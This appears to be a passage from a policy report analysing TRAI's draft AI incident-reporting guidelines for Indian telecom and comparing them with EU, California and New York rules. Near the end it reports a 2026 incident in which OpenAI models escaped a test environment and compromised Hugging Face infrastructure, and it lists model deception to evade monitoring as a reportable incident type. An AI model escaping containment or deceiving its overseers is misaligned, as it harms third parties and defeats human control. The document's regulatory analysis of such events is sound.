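Operators can fairly object that another duty would make them report the same event again. In the version with an attacker, an operator that suspects an intruder at 2 pm must notify CERT-In and the DoT by 8 pm, while its engineers may still be checking that service has fully returned. By 2 pm the next day, it must send further details to the DoT and the first part of the outage report to TRAI. The root cause analysis is due by 7 pm on the fourth day. The operator would therefore make five submissions even without an AI report, and more if the network is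 designated as critical or customer data leaked.

The reports to the DoT and TRAI would contain much of the same information, since both ask how many people the failure affected, where it happened and what the operator did about it. If an operator tells the DoT at noon that 90,000 customers lost service and tells TRAI two hours later that the number was 400,000, the two bodies will have different accounts of the same outage. The operator's lawyers may then insist on comparing every figure before any report goes out, which would delay all the reports. The burden would be heaviest for small operators, where the engineer repairing the network may also be filling in the forms.

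Some repetition is justified because the recipients need the information for different purposes. CERT-In needs to know an attacker's methods quickly so that it can warn banks and hospitals, and the Data Protection Board needs to know whose data leaked. Neither has much use for an account of how a beamforming model was trained. Filing a single report with one body would save operators work, but the other bodies would then depend on it to pass on the right details in time.

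The objection is also weaker for the failures that Agarwal and Nene worry about most. A biased or slowly drifting model would usually trigger no other incident report, so the new duty would duplicate nothing. For an accidental outage like the district case, the overlap is between two duties to TRAI, which TRAI could remove without asking any other agency.

### A single form

The simplest remedy is for TRAI to use one form for both duties. It could add "AI system" to the list of primary reasons and ask whether AI contributed to the outage, with "suspected" as a possible answer. The second part could ask for the application, the version and the level of automation. TRAI changed other reporting formats by direction in January 2025, so it could probably add these fields without amending the regulations.

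The deadlines would also fit fairly well. On the second day, the operator in the district outage could report a confirmed AI failure in the first part of the form. The second part would be due two and a half days later, which is enough time to describe the faulty command but perhaps not to obtain the vendor's logs. Failures without an outage would still need a separate form and a deadline that did not depend on when service failed.

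A single form for all the agencies would be harder to design. If it included every field that CERT-In, the DoT, TRAI and the Data Protection Board might want, operators would have to skip most of it for most incidents. A better design would be a common first page with the operator's name, the time, the place, the number of people affected and a contact person, followed by a separate annex for each agency. The number of people affected would at least be the same in every report, and a correction on the first page could update all of them.

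### A shared portal

With a shared portal, the operator would enter the facts once. The form could include questions about whether the operator suspects an attack and whether personal data may have leaked, and the software would use the answers to forward the report to CERT-In, the DoT or the Data Protection Board. TRAI already has part of this system. Its 2024 direction requires operators to submit outage and performance reports through an online portal, with a direct connection between their systems and TRAI's.

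The main obstacle is administrative. CERT-In belongs to a different ministry from the DoT, and the Data Protection Board has its own legal duties. They would all have to agree on which fields to include, who has access and what counts as the official time of receipt. Operators would also need another way to report when the portal was down or their own networks were under attack, and CERT-In's phone and fax numbers could be useful then.

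Security is a more serious concern, because a portal with details of unrepaired weaknesses in every large Indian network would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Each agency should see only the parts it needs, and the most sensitive technical evidence could stay outside the portal until an investigator asked for it.

Agarwal and Nene propose a less ambitious option, a single anonymised repository run by TRAI or TEC. It would prevent several agencies from building separate AI databases, but operators would still have to report to CERT-In and the DoT under other laws.

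### Letting one report satisfy another duty

TRAI could also treat a report under one rule as satisfying another. For example, when an attack on an AI system causes an outage, TRAI could accept a copy of the operator's 24-hour report to the DoT as the early notice of an AI incident. That report already gives the number of users affected, the duration, the area and the remedies.

TRAI could accept a report made to another agency instead of requiring its own, but it cannot waive other agencies' requirements. CERT-In set its six-hour deadline in directions under the Information Technology Act, so an operator that reported an attack only to TRAI would still breach those directions. For a report to TRAI to count for every agency, the government would have to change the other agencies' rules too.

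A report to the DoT should also count only as the early notice. The DoT's rules do not require the model's version or an explanation of its decision, and a report about an intruder may hardly mention the AI system. If such a report satisfied the whole duty, TRAI would lose the details that justify a separate AI rule. TRAI should also require a copy, since it cannot use a report held only by the DoT to warn other operators.

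TRAI could start with the most useful changes, which are combining its own forms and accepting copies of other agencies' reports as early notices. The agencies could then build a shared portal once they knew which fields they all used. If they built it before TRAI had settled its severity criteria, they would probably have to rebuild part of it.

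## Legal force, penalties and the incentive to stay silent

TRAI calls its draft "guidelines", but guidelines cannot by themselves oblige anyone to report. An operator that sends no report breaks no law unless a statute, a regulation, a direction or a licence condition requires it to follow them.

Press accounts of TRAI's draft do not name a statutory basis for the duty to report serious AI incidents or mention a penalty for breaching it. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which TRAI wants to apply to telecom, cannot give the duty legal force because they describe a framework "supported by voluntary measures". If the final text lacks a statutory basis and a penalty, TRAI will need a second legal instrument to enforce the duty.

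### The powers TRAI already has

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997 gives TRAI several ways to make operators report. The government could also act under the Telecommunications Act, 2023.

| Route | Who must act | What it can cover | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines alone | TRAI | Any use of AI in telecom | None |
| Order for information (section 12) | TRAI | An operator's affairs | Arguably a fine under section 29 |
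| Direction (section 13) | TRAI | Licence compliance, service quality and a few other functions | A fine under section 29 |
| Regulations (section 36) | TRAI, though Parliament can change or annul them | The purposes of the Act | Financial penalties set in the regulations |
| Condition of an authorisation | The government, on TRAI's advice | Network operations and security | A civil penalty under the 2023 Act |

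An order for information is the quickest option. TRAI can require any operator, at any time, to supply written information about its affairs, so it could ask operators to report every serious AI incident from the last quarter without making a new rule. However, TRAI has to know what to ask for, and an operator that had never looked for AI causes could truthfully answer that it had no incidents to report.

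TRAI can also open an inquiry, in which an operator's directors and managers must hand over relevant documents. The same duty applies to anyone who has had business dealings with them, which could include an equipment vendor. In the district outage, TRAI could then demand the forecasts behind the faulty command from the vendor, even if the operator had no contractual right to see them. Such a demand would be harder to enforce against a vendor abroad, and an inquiry cannot recover logs that the vendor has already deleted.

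A direction suits a continuing duty better. TRAI's existing outage rule is a direction under section 13, so TRAI could use the same instrument for AI failures that interrupt service. But the Act allows directions only on certain functions, such as enforcing licence terms and setting standards of service quality. A requirement that boards approve an AI policy is less closely related to those functions, and an operator could challenge it. The operator would have 30 days to appeal to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal, which tries to decide appeals within 90 days.

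Regulations can go further, because TRAI may make them to carry out the purposes of the Act, which include protecting consumers. TRAI uses them often, and issued four sets of amending regulations between 2 and 9 November 2026, covering matters such as interconnection charges and consumer complaints. It also used draft regulations to propose changes to its spam rules in March, and gave operators' use of AI detection as one reason, according to Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI releases draft Telecom Commercial Communication Preference (Third Amendment) Regulations, 2026* (2026). TRAI therefore probably chose the softer form for AI governance deliberately, which would fit its chairman's stated dislike of excessive prescription.

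Courts can also strike down regulations. In 2015 TRAI ordered operators to credit customers one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day. COAI challenged the regulation, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2016, partly because operators would have paid for dropped calls that were not their fault. An AI rule would invite the same objection if it penalised operators for missing a deadline that passed before they could have known AI was involved.

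### What the 2023 Act changes

The Telecommunications Act, 2023 replaces licences with authorisations, but it has so far changed little about TRAI's enforcement powers. In the official text of the 1997 Act as of June 2026, the only change marked as coming from the 2023 Act concerns who may become TRAI's chairperson or a member.

That text still defines a licensee as the holder of a licence under the Telegraph Act of 1885, but TRAI's draft also covers companies authorised under the 2023 Act. A newly authorised operator might argue that it is not a "service provider" and that TRAI cannot give it directions. The argument is weak, because the definition of a service provider "includes" licensees but is not limited to them, and Indian law generally treats a reference to a repealed statute as a reference to its replacement. The argument is somewhat stronger for a company that only runs network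 infrastructure for other operators and serves no customers of its own.

The new authorisations also offer a firmer legal basis for reporting. The government has asked TRAI for advice on the type, scope and conditions of each authorisation (TRAI, 2025). TRAI could recommend a condition that requires AI incident reports, though the government need not accept it. The 2023 Act sets civil penalties of up to 50 million rupees for the most severe breaches of such conditions, 500 times the maximum fine for a first violation of a TRAI direction. This route would probably be slow, and it might not cover operators with older licences until the government amended or replaced those licences.

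### Where TRAI's remit ends

Security incidents are mainly the responsibility of the DoT, which receives operators' reports under the telecom cyber security rules. Security is not among the functions on which TRAI can issue directions. But an attack on a traffic-management system can also cut off customers, and TRAI regulates service quality. TRAI could ask the operator how many people lost service and when it was restored, and leave the DoT to find the intruder.

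TRAI's remit covers AI in network operations to the extent that it affects service. This clearly includes a handover model that drops calls on a new bypass road and an energy-saving model that leaves villages without coverage. A model for ordering spare parts is a doubtful case unless a missing part prolongs an outage.

TRAI has less power over the choice of technology. The 1997 Act lists technological improvements and the type of equipment operators use among the subjects on which TRAI makes recommendations, which do not bind the government. TRAI therefore has a stronger legal basis for requiring an operator to report what a model did than for telling the operator which model to use or how to approve it. The draft does both, so a court could uphold the reporting duty and reject some of the governance duties.

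In 2023, TRAI called for a statutory AI authority for all sectors. It wanted the government to set up the authority immediately, according to Telangana Today's *TRAI moots setting up of statutory authority immediately*. The proposal suggests that TRAI saw a need for legal powers that no existing body had. Because it concerned all sectors, it doesn't imply that TRAI lacks authority over AI in telecom.

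The government can settle any dispute over the boundary, because it can give TRAI binding directions on questions of policy and its decision on whether a question is one of policy is final. If the DoT wanted to receive AI incident reports itself, the government could probably instruct TRAI to leave them to the department, after giving TRAI a chance to comment where practicable.

### Responses to the consultation

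TRAI has extended the comment period, and its consultation page still lists the draft as open, with no submissions posted. COAI, individual operators, equipment vendors and civil society groups have made no known public statements on the draft. COAI hosted the September event at which TRAI's chairman called for safeguards, but he didn't mention a reporting duty there, so hosting the event doesn't show that COAI supports one.

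Operators will probably be concerned about cost. Baburajan expects they may have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cybersecurity controls and staff training. They may also object to reporting the same event twice.

### What silence would cost an operator

Under section 29 of the 1997 Act, an operator that violates a TRAI direction faces a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about 1,000 US dollars). The maximum is 200,000 rupees for a repeat offence, plus another 200,000 for each day a violation continues. TRAI cannot impose this fine itself. It has to file a complaint with a magistrate's court, and nobody else can start the prosecution.

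TRAI can include separate financial penalties in its regulations. Its 2024 quality-of-service regulations set graded penalties from 100,000 to one million rupees, which also apply to false reports.

The basic fine would do little to deter a large operator from staying silent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fraud filter has wrongly suspended 8,000 numbers. Managers expect that a report would become public and drive away 2,000 customers who each pay 200 rupees a month. The operator would lose 4.8 million rupees in revenue over a year. A fine of 100,000 rupees would be far smaller, even if TRAI were certain to discover the missing report.

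| Maximum fine | Chance of discovery at which silence costs as much as reporting |
|---|---|
| 100,000 rupees (first offence) | Never |
| 18.1 million rupees (first offence plus 90 days of daily fines) | 27 per cent |
| 50 million rupees (highest penalty under the 2023 Act) | 10 per cent |

The percentages come from dividing the expected loss by the fine. They assume the operator cares only about money and would receive the maximum penalty, which is unlikely. A court might also treat a missed report as a single violation rather than a continuing one. But the calculation leaves out the damage to an operator's reputation if TRAI discovers a cover-up, which could be much larger than any of these fines.

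Keeping reports confidential changes the result as much as raising the fine does. If TRAI kept the report private and only 200 customers left, the expected loss would fall to 480,000 rupees. With 90 days of daily fines, a 3 per cent chance of discovery would then make reporting cheaper than staying silent.

TRAI can make discovery more likely by inspecting records, which the 1997 Act allows. Suppose an operator has rated 200 incidents moderate, ten of which should have been rated high, and TRAI's inspectors check 20 of the 200 at random. Each misrated incident has only a 10 per cent chance of being in the sample, but the inspectors have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they do, they could then check the other 180. Inspections would be less effective against an operator that never recorded its failures, so inspectors should also start from outages and complaints and check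 whether AI systems were involved.

Personal liability may worry executives more than the company's fine. When a company commits an offence under the 1997 Act, whoever was in charge of its business is also guilty unless they did not know of the offence or exercised all due diligence to prevent it. A director or manager is also liable if their consent or neglect led to the offence. The due diligence defence gives the executive who heads the AI committee a good reason to insist on proper records, but the ignorance defence may make an executive prefer not to hear about doubtful cases.

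### Why an operator might not report

Agarwal and Nene take their list of barriers to reporting, such as a sense that reporting is futile, from research on other fields, not from data on Indian operators. The list is a reasonable set of hypotheses about what Jio or BSNL would do, but it is not evidence.

How much a report threatens an operator's reputation depends on the type of failure. Customers already know about a district-wide outage, and a report adds only that AI caused it. But nobody outside the company may know that a beamforming model has given 30,000 people poor service for six months. Reporting is therefore most damaging to the operator when the public hasn't noticed the failure, which is also when TRAI is least likely to learn about it from other sources.

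A report could also help people who sue an operator. Groups of consumers can bring disputes with operators before the telecom tribunal, and individuals can go to consumer courts. The tribunal can order a party to produce documents, so if an operator admits in a report that nobody tested the fraud filter on prepaid customers, the report could become evidence against it. An operator's lawyers would probably advise it to describe what happened and say as little as possible about why.

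Operators may fear reprisal from TRAI itself. If the operator in the district outage had updated its traffic-management model without the required assessments, an honest report on the outage would also disclose that breach. Without some protection, the operator might prefer to send only the ordinary outage report, which need not mention AI.

Uncertainty about the cause gives even a well-meaning operator a reason to wait. If an engineer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI contributed to a fault, a manager can easily decide that it is too early to report, and may decide the same a week later. A deadline that started when the operator reasonably suspected AI's involvement would leave less room for delay.

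The sense that reporting is futile is the only barrier TRAI can remove without legal power. If an operator reports that its model treats missing traffic data as zero demand, then gets no reply for a year, its engineers will put less effort into the next report. TRAI could give them something in return by sending a short reply on whether other operators have had the same problem.

### Penalties or protection

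The argument for penalties is partly about fairness. If reporting is voluntary in practice, an honest operator bears the cost of reporting and the bad publicity, while a rival that keeps quiet looks safer. Agarwal and Nene blame the lack of regulatory mandates for the sparse coverage of existing incident databases. A penalty also helps an engineer who wants to report, because a manager who objects would have to justify breaking the law.

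The argument for protecting operators who report incidents is that TRAI depends on them for information. An inspector may notice that a report is missing, but cannot easily tell when a filed report leaves out something about a model's behaviour. Heavy penalties could lead operators to file reports that are on time but contain nothing useful. TEC's draft standard already leans towards learning from incidents rather than punishing those who report them.

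Existing law gives little protection to operators that report their own failures. The good-faith clause in the 1997 Act covers the government, TRAI and their officials, not operators. TRAI could still publish a credible policy of not filing complaints over breaches that an operator promptly and fully discloses, because only TRAI can start a prosecution under the Act. The policy would not bind the DoT or CERT-In, or prevent customers from seeking compensation.

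The two approaches are compatible if TRAI punishes concealment and protects disclosure. An operator that reported the district outage within the deadline and admitted skipping an assessment would have to carry out the assessment but would avoid a fine. One that deleted the command log would be prosecuted. Protection should have limits, because an operator could otherwise skip its assessments every year and escape every penalty by admitting it. TRAI could withhold protection for repeated breaches, deliberate harm and reports sent only after the operator learns of an inspection.

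### Evidence from aviation and American telecom

Agarwal and Nene name aviation among the fields that systematically document incidents to prevent repeats. One of the oldest confidential reporting systems is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report unsafe events, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions.

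NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that large numbers of professionals will describe their own mistakes if they trust the recipient. The total doesn't measure how many stayed silent, and it can't by itself establish how much safer the reports have made flying.

The aviation model would work best for near misses inside an operator. If an engineer cancels a change that would have cut off service across a district, no alarm records the near miss, and the engineer has little reason to report it if it might count against a colleague. The model works less well for reports from companies. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but India has only four big mobile operators, so the others could often guess whose network had failed.

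Operators' willingness to report also depends on who receives the reports. The FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports because pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. TRAI would both receive the reports and prosecute. Sending them to TEC instead would only partly solve this problem, since TEC belongs to the department that licenses operators. A university centre might be easier to trust, though it would need a secure system and a clear legal basis for keeping names from TRAI.

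US telecom rules are a closer parallel for large failures. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, has required mobile operators to report major outages since the mid-2000s. An outage generally qualifies if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes without service). The operator must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering the outage, then send an initial report within three days and a final report within 30 days. The FCC presumes the reports are confidential.

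The district outage, with 400,000 customers losing service for five hours, comes to 120 million user-minutes, more than 130 times the American threshold. The three-hour version, which TRAI's current outage rule does not cover, would still exceed that threshold at 72 million user-minutes.

The American system is a useful precedent because it applies to the same kind of company and combines a legal duty with confidentiality. It is only partly comparable, because an operator can count lost user-minutes without admitting anything about the cause, while a duty to report AI incidents requires it to look for the cause and disclose something that may embarrass both the operator and its vendor. The American threshold is also designed for outages, so it does not indicate how many operators would report a biased model.

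### Who would see the reports

Press accounts do not say whether TRAI would publish incident reports, share them with other operators or keep them to itself. The 1997 Act requires TRAI to use its powers transparently, but has no specific clause that keeps operators' reports confidential.

Citizens could request the reports under India's Right to Information Act of 2005, which covers public authorities, including TRAI. The Act exempts trade secrets and commercially confidential information unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure, and it has a separate exemption for security. Before releasing information that an operator had supplied in confidence, TRAI would have to notify the operator and consider its objections. TRAI therefore could not guarantee that reports would stay secret, though it could promise to handle them carefully.

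Requests might also cover incidents that operators never report. The 2005 Act defines information to include facts about a private company that a public authority can obtain under another law. TRAI can demand an operator's records, so a journalist might ask TRAI for records of the moderate incidents in the operator's own database. TRAI could reply that it doesn't hold those records and has no reason of its own to collect them. The final guidelines should address this question, because operators may write less candid entries if they expect outsiders to read them.

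Users need less detail than TRAI does, but they need it sooner. In September, TRAI's chairman said that consumer trust depends on transparency and effective redress when something goes wrong, according to The Pioneer. For the 8,000 people with suspended numbers, transparency would mean a message explaining that an automated filter made a mistake and how to restore their service, but they would not need to know which version of the model was running.

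TRAI could publish a short account of each serious incident after the operator had fixed the fault, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It could also include industry totals in the annual report it already sends to the government for presentation to Parliament. Naming operators in those totals from the first year would probably be unwise, because it could discourage them from reporting. TRAI could begin naming them once its inspections showed that operators were rating incidents in roughly the same way.

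## How the proposal compares with other AI incident rules

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). General-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, can do many different tasks. California began requiring such reports in January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027.

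Most AI in a telecom network is far more specialised, so those rules seldom apply to it. A second reporting rule in the EU's AI Act is closer to TRAI's draft. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which can include safety components in critical digital infrastructure.

### The two tests in the EU rule

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a report only if the system is high-risk and the incident is serious. Under TRAI's draft, reporting depends only on the severity of the incident. If a chatbot in the lowest risk class misled 50,000 customers into losing their phone numbers, an Indian operator could have to report it. Article 73 would not normally cover the same failure, because an ordinary customer service chatbot is not a high-risk system.

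The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
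- serious harm to property or the environment

The high-risk test already excludes much of the AI in a mobile network. Annex III of the Act lists safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure as high-risk. Public telecom networks count as such infrastructure, but a traffic-management system may not be a safety component. The Act's original recitals describe safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, and give fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example.

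The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the definition of a safety component more precise. A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Most of the AI in a radio network fits that description, including models that save energy or aim beams. A system that reserves capacity for emergency calls when the network is congested would more plausibly count as a safety component.

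However, the definition also covers components whose failure endangers health and safety, whatever their purpose. If a traffic-management system can cut off service across a district and leave people unable to call an ambulance, its failure arguably endangers health and safety. A vendor could reasonably rely on the recital, and a regulator could reasonably rely on this second part of the definition. TRAI's draft avoids the dispute because the operator has to record the failure in either case.

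### The district outage under the EU definition

Even if a European regulator treated the traffic-management system as high-risk, the five-hour district outage would probably not count as a serious incident, because engineers could reverse it.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a disruption can be serious if it might cause an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or if it disrupts social and economic activities. An outage that leaves 400,000 people without mobile service would probably meet that standard.

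The examples of irreversible disruption are much more extreme. They include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and the destruction of a satellite that would take years to replace. The district outage would not count as irreversible, because engineers restored the old settings the same evening. It would count if the faulty command had also ruined specialised radio equipment that could not readily be replaced, even though customers' first five hours without service would have been the same.

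The word "irreversible" makes the test a poor fit for software. Most faulty configuration changes can eventually be undone, so a network could fail across a whole country for a week and still not qualify on this ground. The OECD's separate definition of a *serious* AI incident uses almost the same phrase, so TRAI would have the same problem if it used that definition for its top severity level.

The outage could still qualify because of harm to a person. In the sample report, two people could not call an ambulance. Under the draft guidance, a longer stay in hospital counts as serious harm to health. The failure can be an indirect cause, as long as the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. A doctor would therefore have to judge whether an earlier ambulance would have made a difference, and the operator might not learn the answer until weeks later.

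The shops' lost mobile payments would probably not count as harm to property, because the guidance requires damage that leaves property unfit for its intended use. It also suggests that the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the property's purchase price.

The EU rule handles bias differently. Its guidance gives the example of an AI system that decides where to cut electricity during shortages and repeatedly cuts off poorer areas because it uses a proxy for household income. A close telecom equivalent would be a traffic-management model that took capacity from poorer districts first. This could be reportable even if nobody lost service completely, provided the system was high-risk and interfered with people's rights significantly and on a large scale.

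The beamforming failure would be a harder case. Its 30,000 affected customers live on the outskirts of several towns, and living there is not by itself a ground of discrimination. A regulator would need evidence that the poor service was linked to income or ethnicity and broke EU law. It would also have to accept that a performance model is high-risk, which the 2026 recital makes unlikely.

Slow drift is also unlikely to qualify as a serious incident. The guidance lists significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions, so the handover model near the new bypass would count as having malfunctioned. But its 21,000 extra dropped calls would not amount to any of the four harms unless, for example, one was an emergency call and somebody was badly hurt as a result. Agarwal and Nene's complaint about high thresholds therefore holds for the EU. If TRAI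 wants to learn about poor service and gradual failures, it will have to write its own criteria.

### Who reports in the EU

TRAI's draft would place the whole reporting duty on the operator, even when a vendor supplied the AI. The EU gives the main duty to the provider and a supporting role to the deployer. In the district outage, the provider would normally be the vendor, and the deployer would be the operator. An operator that built the system for its own use would be both provider and deployer.

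A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the relevant authorities. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, for example because it has gone out of business, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

The provider reports the incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks whether products comply with the law) in the country where it occurred. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, in the consolidated text as of July 2026, the report is normally due within 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for certain infringements that affect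 people in several EU countries.

The handover between operator and vendor could use up the shortest deadline, which is two days. If an operator took 24 hours to inform its vendor and then waited another 24 for an answer, the deadline would pass before the operator took on the vendor's duties. A careful operator would prepare its own report while it waited. TRAI's arrangement is simpler in this respect because the company that sees the outage also reports it.

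The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, even if the deadline has not arrived. The deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, so a slow investigation does not extend it. TRAI could usefully copy both rules. An operator that found the cause on the second day would have to report then, and one that never looked for the cause would still have to report by the deadline.

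Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. Under the draft guidance, a provider that cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway. TRAI could similarly ask for a provisional report whenever an operator cannot yet rule out a high severity rating.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates, changes to settings and modified log files as possible alterations.

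Such a rule would need an exception for emergency repairs to telecom networks. Restoring the old settings at 7 pm changes the system, but notifying the regulator first would leave a district without service for longer. The EU text restricts alterations made as part of an investigation, so it arguably allows urgent repairs.

The EU rules also require the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. Press accounts of TRAI's draft include nothing comparable. A deadline for TRAI to reply would give operators some evidence that it reads their reports.

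### Relief for sectors that already report

The EU tries to limit duplicate reports. Providers of Annex III systems who are already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The draft guidance applies this relief to digital infrastructure, among other sectors, because of the NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law.

NIS2 requires telecom operators and many other companies to report significant incidents. An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of services, even without an attacker. The district outage would probably qualify as a severe operational disruption. European authorities should therefore learn of it quickly, but under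 a security law rather than the AI Act.

Under the Act, the relief depends on whether the *provider* has an equivalent duty, but the draft guidance applies it to whole sectors. In the district outage, NIS2 would require the operator to report the disruption to its service. The vendor might have no NIS2 duty to report an outage in another company's network, yet by the guidance's interpretation it would not have to report the outage under the AI Act either.

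The guidance also seems inconsistent. One passage describes how an operational disruption reported under NIS2 can become a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. A later passage limits reports from the same sectors to violations of fundamental rights. In the notice that opened the consultation on the draft, *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission specifically asked for feedback and examples on how the rule interacts with other reporting regimes, so the drafters evidently knew this part was unsettled.

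In practice, reports on network disruption would go to the cybersecurity authorities, and reports on discrimination would go to the AI authorities. India could not easily copy this division, because its cyber rules mostly leave out accidental outages and no other Indian body receives reports on biased network models, so TRAI would need to collect information on both.

### When the EU rule takes effect

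Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes no exception for the chapter on incident reporting. It does make exceptions for the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties of providers and deployers. The Digital Omnibus postponed those sections to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The reporting rule therefore has practically no high-risk systems to apply to until 2 December 2027.

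The European Union explained the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. TRAI faces a smaller version of this problem. If its guidelines took effect before it published the severity criteria and report format, operators would have to report incidents but could not do so consistently.

Systems already in use may stay outside the EU rule for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the EU's amending regulation, this exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. An operator could therefore install a 2027 traffic-management model at more sites in 2029 without bringing it under the Act.

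Machine learning makes the exemption hard to apply. If an operator retrains a model every month on new traffic data, the model may behave quite differently after two years even though its design hasn't changed. Press accounts of TRAI's draft mention no exemption for existing systems. A general exemption would be a mistake, because the oldest models have often drifted furthest from their training data.

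The EU's penalties are far heavier than TRAI's. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' law-firm summary, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). €15 million is more than 10,000 times the maximum fine for a first violation of a TRAI direction.

### EU reports from the makers of large models

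Article 55 of the AI Act sets a separate duty for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. They must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The duty applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

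A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, gives more exact deadlines. Companies that sign it have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

An incident in 2026 tested this duty before the rule for high-risk systems had any practical effect. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without naming the company behind the models, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena,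 2026) argues that the case shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. One difficulty is that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, but TNW reports that OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to an internal model it had never released.

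OpenAI filed a report on the German wiki in TNW's headline, but nobody has explained under which obligation. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied.

A telecom regulator would also find it hard to write reporting rules for near misses. If an engineer stops an AI model from cutting off a district's network service, there is no harm to measure and no obvious moment for a reporting deadline to start. TRAI could set a separate, longer deadline for near misses, perhaps with a quarterly summary of those in high-risk systems.

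### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws also apply to developers of very large models, which the laws call frontier models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, is classed as "large" and has additional duties.

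SB 53 requires developers to report four types of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury (the weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves)
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

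A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, giving the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last item would cover an accident during a test like OpenAI's, but only if the event met one of the four definitions. The Hugging Face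 breach apparently caused no death or injury, so it would probably have to qualify through deception or a catastrophic risk.

Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about serious risks. Press accounts of TRAI's draft mention no such protection for telecom operators' engineers.

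California's rules on confidentiality are more settled than India's. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information. TRAI would have to decide requests for reports case by case under the Right to Information Act. California's summary may contain little in its first years, since only a handful of companies train frontier models and the threshold for an incident is very high.

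From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

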